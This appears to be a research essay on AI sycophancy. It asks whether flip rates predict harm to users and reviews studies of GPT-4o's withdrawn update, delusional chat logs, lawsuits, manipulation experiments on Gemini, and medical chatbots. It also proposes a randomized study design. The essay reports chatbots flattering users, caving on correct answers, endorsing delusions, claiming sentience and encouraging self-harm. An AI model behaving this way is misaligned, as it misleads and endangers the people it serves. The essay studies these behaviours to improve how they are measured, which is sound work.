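This evidence covers only personal guidance, so it excludes disputes over plain facts. It also records how Claude behaved without measuring the effect on users. At least 22% of people seeking guidance had also turned to friends, professionals or other sources, so a concession from Claude was often only one of several opinions they heard.

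### Why the logs can't show the effect of a concession

Even if a laboratory knew what every user believed after the conversation, it couldn't measure the effect of capitulation by comparing users who got a concession with users who got a firm reply, because the two groups would contain different kinds of people.

In an invented example, 200 mistaken users push back, 100 insistently and 100 tentatively. Whatever the assistant says, 90% of the insistent users and 40% of the tentative ones will stay wrong. The assistant gives way to 80 of the insistent users and 20 of the tentative ones.

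| | Assistant conceded | Assistant held firm |
|---|---|---|
| Insistent users | 72 of 80 stay wrong | 18 of 20 stay wrong |
| Tentative users | 8 of 20 stay wrong | 32 of 80 stay wrong |
| All users | 80 of 100 stay wrong | 50 of 100 stay wrong |

The logs would show a 30-point gap even though the assistant's reply changed nobody's mind. An analyst could compare insistent users with each other, but the logs contain only what users typed, not how sure they were. The bias could also hide a real effect if the assistant concedes mainly to careful users who explain their reasoning, because they may be the most likely to check the answer afterwards.

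The laboratory doesn't observe what the user ends up believing either. A user who types "ok, thanks" after a concession may be convinced or may have given up on the assistant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from ChatGPT users who gave up on it. Some tested it with deliberately flawed proposals, some compared it with other sources, and one lost trust in it because it contradicted itself. These accounts come from people who noticed the problem and wrote about it, so they don't show how many others missed it.

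### Do people act on a chatbot's advice?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done after talking to GPT-4o. They ran the study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model, and a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

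Among people who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had only talked about hobbies. The 16-point difference is much less striking than the 75.6% figure, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

The trial also can't show how many people would have done the same thing without advice, since everyone talked to a chatbot. Someone advised to exercise more may have been planning to anyway. But people who found the advice surprising were more likely to follow it, which suggests that not everyone was just carrying out existing plans.

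Participants didn't seem much more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe followed the advice. If an assistant's final answer is wrong because it capitulated, many users would probably act on it.

People who received advice on a personal issue fared about as well as those who received advice about hobbies. They felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but the two groups were about the same at the follow-up. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed clinically significant symptoms of anxiety or depression, with no detectable difference between groups.

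This is reassuring about ordinary advice from GPT-4o, but not about bad advice, because the researchers' software replaced potentially harmful replies (0.09% of the total) before participants saw them. Each participant also had only one short conversation, and none were selected for being in crisis.

Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between how sycophantic the chatbot was overall and whether people took its advice. When they later broke sycophancy into parts, they found that people who received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice. They hadn't assigned flattery at random, so this could be because people looking for approval both draw more flattery from a chatbot and are keener to follow its advice.

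### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

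Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one, OpenAI recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and how much people used ChatGPT.

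The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like OpenAI's update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

User ratings may also have helped cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

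The episode shows that a company can measure whether users are pleased and still miss a large increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's account reports no measurements of users' beliefs or decisions, so it can't tell us how the update affected them. Assigning users at random in an A/B test prevents differences between insistent and tentative users from biasing the comparison, and OpenAI could have asked people in both groups what they had decided.

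User ratings are a poor measure of whether an assistant's capitulation changed what users believe or decide. In Sharma's data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that had left them with a distorted belief, and much less often to conversations that had led them to act against their values. People complain about advice they regret, but they usually don't know when they have adopted a false belief.

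### Chat logs from people with delusions

The most serious reported harms involve people who developed delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot, the kind of spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

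About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of its messages, and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. The paper puts the overall rate of sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures seem too high, because they include messages that merely summarise what the user said, which a good therapist also does.

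Chatbots also encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts. The paper gives two inconsistent figures, 17% and 33%, for how often they encouraged or facilitated violence after users expressed violent thoughts about other people.

In these logs, chatbots endorsed and elaborated delusions in real conversations, some of which ended terribly. We can't tell from the logs whether sycophancy caused the delusions. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so we don't know whether the 19 users received more sycophancy than anyone else.

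Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to work out who was influencing whom, apparently in the same 19 people's logs. Their statistical model predicts whether each message will endorse a delusion from the messages before it. The influence of a delusional message fades over time:

influence after t turns = initial strength × ½^(t / half-life)

The strengths are in log-odds, so an influence of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion. The last column follows from the formula.

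| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Strength after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |

Chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users than users have on chatbots, as Mehta and colleagues emphasise, but a single message has almost no influence in either direction after three turns. Each side's tendency to repeat itself lasts much longer. If this also holds for ordinary errors, a chatbot that has accepted a user's error will tend to keep endorsing it, and the user will keep hearing it.

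Mehta and colleagues' model fitted the logs significantly better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user. This doesn't prove that the chatbot did so, because an unmeasured cause could produce the same pattern. For example, lack of sleep may make a person more delusional by the hour, and a chatbot that extends their ideas may state the next one just before they would have stated it themselves. The researchers acknowledge that such causes could distort their results. They say an experiment would give better evidence but would be unethical.

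### Reports of harm

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, studied a larger group in less detail. They analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, about half of them by the affected person and half by relatives, partners or others. (The group also supplied some of the logs in the two previous studies, so the same people may appear more than once.)

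Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The chatbot didn't necessarily disagree in the other 52, since the form for relatives and friends had no question about this. Of all 185, 56.8% mentioned isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

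In most of the 86 accounts with a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this period started with the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory across chats, but that the cluster of cases may just reflect growing use. The faulty update lasted only a few days, so it can't explain six months of cases by itself. The support group began collecting accounts in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer would have been fresh in people's minds.

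The researchers describe their findings as an early warning, not as evidence of how common these harms are or what causes them. Everyone in the sample had come forward to report that a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew, and nobody verified the accounts. Almost a third of the accounts mentioned an earlier mental illness.

### Allegations in court

Several lawsuits against OpenAI go further and claim that ChatGPT caused a particular act. One, described by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, alleges that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later died by suicide. In another, reported by Carroll (2026) in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, a man with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. A third, reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT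 fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for her to murder him.

Other claims are less specifically about chatbots agreeing with users. In a lawsuit reported in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

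These are all allegations by one side, not findings by a court. A plaintiff can quote the most damaging passages from a very long conversation, and even an accurate quotation shows only what the chatbot wrote. To decide whether the chatbot's replies caused the act, a court has to consider what the person would have done if the replies had been different, which the logs don't show either. The alleged agreement also may not have been a capitulation, because a chatbot can endorse a delusion without ever having disputed it.

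Clinicians, like courts, can draw on medical records and accounts from people who knew the person. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a published case report, clinicians judged that the chatbot and several other factors had contributed to one patient's behaviour and worsening mental state, but that the chatbot was not the primary cause of the psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

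## Do sycophancy scores predict effects on people?

A laboratory can easily count how often a model capitulates, but it rarely sees what users go on to believe or do. A laboratory that reports a lower flip rate as good news for users is treating the flip rate as a surrogate measure, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. This works only if models with better sycophancy scores also do less harm to their users. Very few studies have measured both the scores and the harm, and none appears to have compared flip rates with the effect of capitulation on users.

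### One model in four versions

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University, is the most direct attempt to answer this question. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on published benchmarks, then gave the same versions to people. The default version had no added instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version led with agreement and raised doubts gently, and the strongly sycophantic version had instructions never to say the user was wrong.

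In the first user study, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy proposals: stricter content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated their agreement and confidence on five-point scales before and after. In the second, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them using feedback from one version. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being shown which version had given the feedback.

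| Measure | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Benchmark: accuracy on exam questions, no user pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| People: discussions in which the opinion rating changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| People: discussions in which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
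| People: average gain in writing score | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The four versions had about the same level of knowledge but behaved very differently under pressure. People still changed their opinion rating about equally often with each version (p = .671), and the quality of their final emails didn't differ detectably (p = .959).

Although the frequency of change doesn't show it, the objective version moved people's ratings 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposal than the default did (p = .002). The odds of a fall in people's confidence in their opinion were also about five times as high with the objective version as with the default. This second result is less certain, because the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction (p = .056) and average confidence changed by similar amounts. It also doesn't follow the benchmark ranking,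 since confidence fell least often with the default rather than with the strongly sycophantic version.

Participants approved least of the objective version, which resisted pressure best. They rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respecting their viewpoint, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They rated their satisfaction with it 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the default. The default and the two sycophantic versions got similar ratings. But the objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

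### What the user studies could have missed

These results are weak evidence that capitulation is harmless. The policy proposals had no correct answer for an assistant to abandon. The strongly sycophantic version also gave people little to object to, and discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges. (The researchers had planned for at least four, but a fault in the interface let some participants stop early.)

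The samples were modest too. The 597 discussions work out at about 150 per version, so the uncertainty in a comparison between two versions is roughly:

standard error = √(2 × 0.37 × 0.63 / 150) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

This study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 points, which is about 2.8 times its standard error. The true threshold is probably higher, because each person contributed three discussions. If one discussion in ten contained a capitulation, and each had the 30-point effect from the earlier invented example, the overall difference would be 3 points, which this study would almost certainly miss.

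The writing study was more precise, but it doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. Its 95% confidence interval for the strongly sycophantic version runs from 0.11 points worse than the default to 0.19 points better. People gained only 0.29 points with the default, so strong sycophancy could have reduced their improvement by over a third. Nearly two-thirds of the participants rated their English as advanced, so many of them had little to gain from any feedback.

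The study has only four versions of one model, so it can't show whether a benchmark score predicts effects on people, and much larger samples wouldn't fix that. Chance alone would put four versions in the predicted order 1 time in 24. The choice of benchmark would also change the prediction. The objective and strongly sycophantic versions were 73 points apart in the test with repeated challenges, but only 11 points apart in a test where the user questioned the answer once (4.2% and 15.4% of answers became wrong).

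Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of a link. Across their 30 tasks, the chatbot tended to drive people's choices apart more in tasks where it agreed with and flattered them more (p < .01), but this compares tasks, not models.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked a similar question about manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study with 10,101 participants. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how often it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. They note that if the two were strongly associated, developers could judge a model's likely impact from its behaviour before releasing it. Developers would need the same kind of association between flip rates and effects on users to rely on flip rates in this way.

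The team ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investing and health supplements in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their position from 0 to 100. A control group then read cards with one-sided arguments, and everyone else talked to the model for at least five turns. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The team also instructed it to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants and, with the other half, not to deceive them or invent information.

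Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if the person crossed the midpoint to the model's side, and as strengthened if the person started at the midpoint or on the model's side and moved further in that direction. They also recorded what people were willing to do. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment to a campaign group. Participants didn't find out until the end that the group was fictitious.

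A language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the other model.

Although the first model used the tactics more often, it didn't differ significantly from the second on any measure in the policy experiments. Both models did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs and getting people to agree to sign a petition. Manipulative instructions sometimes helped on the other topics, strengthening more beliefs about investing and flipping more about supplements. The team counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether more frequent tactics caused those differences.

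The link is probably weak partly because a total count combines tactics with opposite associations. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged a group of people or made the user doubt their surroundings. Appeals to fear may have backfired, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. These are correlations within the conversations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested.

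The version of Gemini without manipulative instructions still argued for one side. In the political experiments described earlier, one-sided facts produced most of the change in attitudes, and both versions could supply such facts.

The effect also varied by country and topic. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the model was most effective on investing and least on health. In Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that success on one topic doesn't predict success on another, and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

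A capitulation rate has the same weakness as a total count of tactics, because it adds up events that may affect users very differently. Suppose model A capitulates in 10% of disputes, all about facts that users can easily check, and the capitulation effect is 5 percentage points. Model B capitulates in 5% of disputes, all about long calculations, and the effect is 30 points. The number of extra wrong beliefs per 1,000 disputes is then:

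Model A: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5

Model B: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 15

Model B has half the capitulation rate but misleads three times as many people. The capitulation rate would still be a good guide to one model's progress if training reduced every kind of capitulation equally. It is much less reliable for ranking different models.

Capitulation also differs from manipulation in that a mistaken user has nothing to resist when the assistant concedes, whereas people can resist a manipulative tactic. How often an assistant capitulates might therefore predict harm better than how often it uses such tactics, but nobody has tested this.

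### Medical knowledge that didn't reach the user

Medical chatbots are an example of test scores that didn't predict results with users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

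When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many users left these correct suggestions out of their answers. Users might likewise not adopt an error that an assistant concedes to, and a score based only on the assistant's replies would not measure this.

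Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical-exam questions about the same conditions, but the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient, a setup closer to the scripted user in a flip-rate test. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. They also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. How often they named a relevant condition was unrelated to how often real users did in the same scenarios.

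The study by Bean and colleagues is only indirect evidence about sycophancy scores, and its data are from August to October 2024. Current assistants answer more factual questions correctly and may be better at asking for missing details, though Bean and colleagues doubt that higher exam scores alone would fix the problem. Because the study covered only three models, it mainly shows that the tests couldn't predict which scenarios people would struggle with. It provides much less evidence about whether models with better scores serve people better, which a laboratory comparing flip rates needs to know.

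*ChatBench* (2025) found a similarly weak relationship when people answered benchmark questions with an AI's help. Across questions, the AI's accuracy on its own correlated at only 0.26 with how much it improved people's accuracy, explaining about 7% of the variation. Predictions based on both the AI's accuracy and people's accuracy without help correlated at 0.55 to 0.63 with people's actual accuracy when they used the AI. A flip rate might also predict more if researchers combined it with information about users, such as how often they are wrong when they push back.

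### Which kind of sycophancy?

A sycophancy score could also fail to predict an effect because it measures a different behaviour from the one that causes the effect. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for anything from accepting a false claim to avoiding criticism that might hurt the user's feelings.

Benchmarks built on these different definitions can disagree about the same model. SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which mostly tests how models respond to people's personal problems, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. Benchmarks don't always test the same version of a model, which might explain some of the disagreement. The wording of the test can also affect the results, as Gupta and colleagues showed for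 SycEval.

Naveed and Fain's results show a milder version of the same problem within a single model. The strongly sycophantic version was the quickest to give up correct answers. But when a user said they liked a piece of work, the default version gave warmer feedback slightly more often (in 94.7% of comparisons, against 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic version).

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they often disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average ratings were much more stable, and the researchers gave the highest average rating to changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback.

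Capitulation is therefore one of the field's clearest examples of sycophancy. It also belongs to the most studied category, open agreement with a user's factual error, which 44 of the 70 papers covered. But the largest experiments on people studied other behaviours, such as endorsing someone's conduct in a quarrel or supplying one-sided political facts. Researchers can't use those experiments to validate a flip rate, because a model could stop capitulating on facts and still show these other behaviours.

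Legislators may also need this missing evidence. Ye and colleagues describe three state bills in California and New York that define sycophancy by its consequences. One, California's SB 1119, covers behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". To show that it met such a standard, a company would need evidence of which behaviours impair people's decisions, and by how much, in addition to a flip rate.

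### Checking scores against human judgement

Most sycophancy benchmarks don't check whether people would see the behaviour as sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found only one study in its sample that used human raters. Those raters judged the model's overall performance, not its sycophancy.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, tried to fill that gap. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and another user and rated the chatbot. The researchers narrowed 30 initial statements down to eight, which fall into three groups:

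- Uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions.
- Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
- Excitement, meaning enthusiasm about the conversation and the user.

The scale distinguishes chatbots instructed to be sycophantic from chatbots instructed to challenge the user. Readers gave the sycophantic chatbots an average score of 4.09 out of 5 in the second study and 3.94 in the third, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for the others. Readers trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. Uncritical agreement, the part of the scale closest to capitulation, had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01 and 0.02 in the two studies).

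Rehani and colleagues also had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash apply the scale to 838 conversations, and concluded that automated raters can do what human raters do. The models' ratings distinguished the two kinds of chatbot but exaggerated the contrast. On excitement, human readers' ratings of the two kinds differed by about 0.4 points, while the three models' ratings differed by 1.9 to 2.2 points. A laboratory that relied on a model's ratings could greatly overestimate how different two assistants seem to people.

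The scale would also be an awkward measure of capitulation. Rehani and colleagues designed it for conversations with no correct answer, so none of its statements covers whether the chatbot said something false. In the oven example, an assistant that politely corrects the cook and then gives in could score lower for uncritical agreement than one that accepts 400 °F from the start, because it disagreed once. Both leave the cook with the same wrong temperature. A curt "you're right, it's 400" would also score low on flattery and excitement.

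The readers were also judging someone else's conversation. Rehani and colleagues point out that the person receiving the agreement may find it harder to notice than a reader would. Most of the students in Bo's experiment didn't notice it. The three studies recorded what readers thought of the chatbot, including whether they trusted it and would want to use it, but not whether anyone believed what it said or acted on it.

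## How could a flip rate be validated against human decisions?

Medical researchers, like a laboratory that counts flips, often measure a surrogate for the outcome they care about. It can take years to find out whether a drug prolongs life, so a trial often measures blood pressure or tumour size instead. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Some surrogates have failed badly, and statisticians have developed ways to test them.

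### A marker that improved while patients died

People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die. The drugs flecainide and encainide suppress those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed in a preliminary test. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

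*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate tend to do better, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain that flecainide also slows electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a dangerous rhythm in muscle that is short of blood. Counting extra beats in the preliminary test didn't reveal that risk. They also argue that doctors later applied the result too widely, to heart conditions the trial never covered.

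A flip rate could fail in the same way if training taught an assistant to hold firm but also made it curt, so that its firm replies persuaded fewer people. The figures below are invented and cover mistaken users who object to a correct answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant capitulates | 40 of 100 disputes | 10 of 100 disputes |
| Users still wrong after a capitulation | 85% | 85% |
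| Users still wrong after a firm reply | 55% | 68% |
| Users still wrong overall | 67 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The capitulation rate falls by three-quarters, and slightly more people end up wrong.

### How medicine tests a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*, he wanted a surrogate for which testing whether a treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid way to test whether it changes the true outcome. Applied to capitulation, his criteria come to roughly this:

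1. Whether the assistant capitulates predicts whether the user ends up wrong.
2. Training that changes how often the assistant capitulates also changes how often users end up wrong.
3. Capitulation accounts for all of the training's effect on users. Once we know whether the assistant capitulated, knowing which version of it the user had tells us nothing more.

The third criterion can be written as an equation:

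P(user wrong | capitulated or not, version) = P(user wrong | capitulated or not)

The curt assistant fails this test, because a firm reply leaves 55% of users wrong with one version and 68% with the other.

The third criterion is very hard to establish, since a trial that finds no remaining difference may just have been too small to detect one. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, write that Prentice's criteria remain important as ideas but haven't led to convincing claims that any surrogate works. Doctors also can't randomly choose whose tumour shrinks, so healthier patients may do better on both the surrogate and the outcome. AI researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which users see a capitulation.

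Statisticians now prefer to compare many trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true outcome, then check how well the first effect predicts the second. They usually summarize the result with R², the share of the variation in one effect that the other explains.

In breast cancer, for example, one marker is good at predicting which patients will do well but nearly useless for predicting which drugs will help. The marker is whether the surgeon finds no cancer left after drug treatment. Buyse and colleagues report that patients with no cancer left had less than half the rate of relapse and other serious events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a drug's effect on the marker explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events.

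They give three reasons why this can happen, and all three could apply to assistants. A treatment can affect the outcome by another route, as curtness does in the example. A third factor can affect both measures. For example, hard questions make models capitulate more and make users wrong more often. And people can react to the surrogate itself. Doctors may give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours haven't disappeared, and users who notice a capitulation may look up the answer.

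Validating a flip rate therefore requires two studies. One measures how a capitulation affects what a user believes and decides, and the other tests whether fewer users end up wrong when they use models with lower flip rates.

### Assigning the reply at random

In the first study, each participant would answer a factual question and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before the assistant says anything. The researchers would then know who was mistaken, who was right and who had no firm view. The assistant gives its answer with a short explanation, and the participant can accept it or object in their own words. When someone objects, the software picks one of three replies at random. With the oven question, they might look like this:

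| Reply | Assistant said 356, user says 400 | Assistant said 320, user says 356 |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes | Apologises and agrees on 400 | Apologises and agrees on 356 |
| Holds firm briefly | Repeats 356 | Repeats 320 |
| Holds firm with reasons | Repeats 356 and shows the arithmetic | Repeats 320 with faulty arithmetic |

If the participant only asks "are you sure?", the conceding assistant switches to a wrong answer that the researchers chose in advance.

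The study needs the brief firm reply because a laboratory can stop a model from reversing without making it better at explaining itself. If only the reply with reasons helps people, lowering the flip rate does little by itself. The concession and the brief reply should be equally long and equally polite, so that any difference in their effects comes from the answer.

The right-hand column covers users who are right. The study needs them because results from mistaken users alone could only favour a stubborn assistant. With both groups, the researchers can subtract the number of users a firm assistant talks out of a correct belief from the number it corrects.

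The study needs four measurements.

- **Belief.** Participants give a final answer to the original question.
- **Confidence.** They rate it again from 0 to 100.
- **A paid decision.** They receive £1 and can stake any part of it on their answer, doubling the stake if they are right and losing it if they are wrong.
- **A delayed retest.** Two weeks later they answer a reworded version of the question without the assistant.

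Participants should also be free to look things up before they stake money. In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, Akbulut and colleagues barred people from leaving the browser window because they could otherwise have discovered that the charities were invented. That restriction was sensible there, but in this study it would remove one of the main ways a suspicious user can avoid relying on a bad answer.

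The researchers should also ask participants how expert they consider themselves. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant that advised on every financial decision with one that sometimes declined to advise, keeping the quality of the advice the same. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice from the assistant that sometimes declined, while people who didn't tended to accept less of it. Capitulation might also affect the two groups differently, which an average across all participants could hide.

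A study under way at MIT has some of these features. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers first benchmark leading models, then randomly assign people to different levels of sycophancy and measure their opinions and the quality of their decisions. They vary how much the AI flatters people and how far its answer leans towards what they believe. A capitulation, though, also involves a correct answer that the user has already seen.

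### How many people would it take?

Suppose 45% of mistaken users make the wrong decision after a concession and 35% do after a firm reply. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.45 − 0.35)² ≈ 373

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much individual decisions vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference.

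Three groups of 373 therefore require 1,119 people who object. If the researchers want separate answers for mistaken users, testing users and users who are right, they need 1,119 of each, or 3,357 in total. If a fifth of participants skip the retest, each group must start with 467 people to end with 373.

Detecting a smaller effect, or a difference in effect between subgroups, takes many more people. A difference of 5 points, 40% against 35%, takes about 1,468 people per group. Testing whether the effect is 10 points larger in one half of the sample than in the other, such as experts compared with novices, takes about 1,492 per group, roughly four times the original number.

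Using each participant several times would save money, but someone who has seen the assistant give in once may treat its next reply differently. The cleanest design therefore uses only each person's first dispute.

### People who never object

Many participants will accept the assistant's answer and so never reach the random assignment. If one person in five objects to a correct answer and everyone gets only one question, the researchers need to recruit 5,595 people to get 1,119 objections. They could recruit fewer by giving each person up to five questions and stopping at the first objection. If each question independently had a 20% chance of provoking an objection, 67% of participants would object at some point, and 1,665 recruits would be enough. The real number would be higher, because some people rarely object.

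Researchers could show a random half of participants a line saying that they are welcome to question the assistant. If the line produces more objections, the researchers can check whether capitulation has a different effect in that half. That would give some idea of how capitulation affects people who need encouragement to speak up. This approach is better than telling everyone to object, because people who object on instruction don't necessarily doubt the answer, and a concession might mean little to them.

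The researchers also can't use people who stayed silent as a comparison group for people who objected. Those who objected were probably already surer of themselves, so they might have ended up wrong more often whatever the assistant said. Silent participants should still complete every measurement, because some will have privately kept their wrong answer.

A study could also assign people to an assistant at the start and compare everyone, including those who never object. This avoids the selection problem but dilutes the effect. If one person in five objects, a 10-point effect among objectors becomes a 2-point effect overall, and detecting a difference between 35% and 37% takes about 9,000 people per group.

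The diluted comparison is still the right one for real models. Models give different first answers, some more convincing than others, so different people object to each one. If researchers compared only the objectors, a model with excellent explanations could look bad because only its most stubborn users objected.

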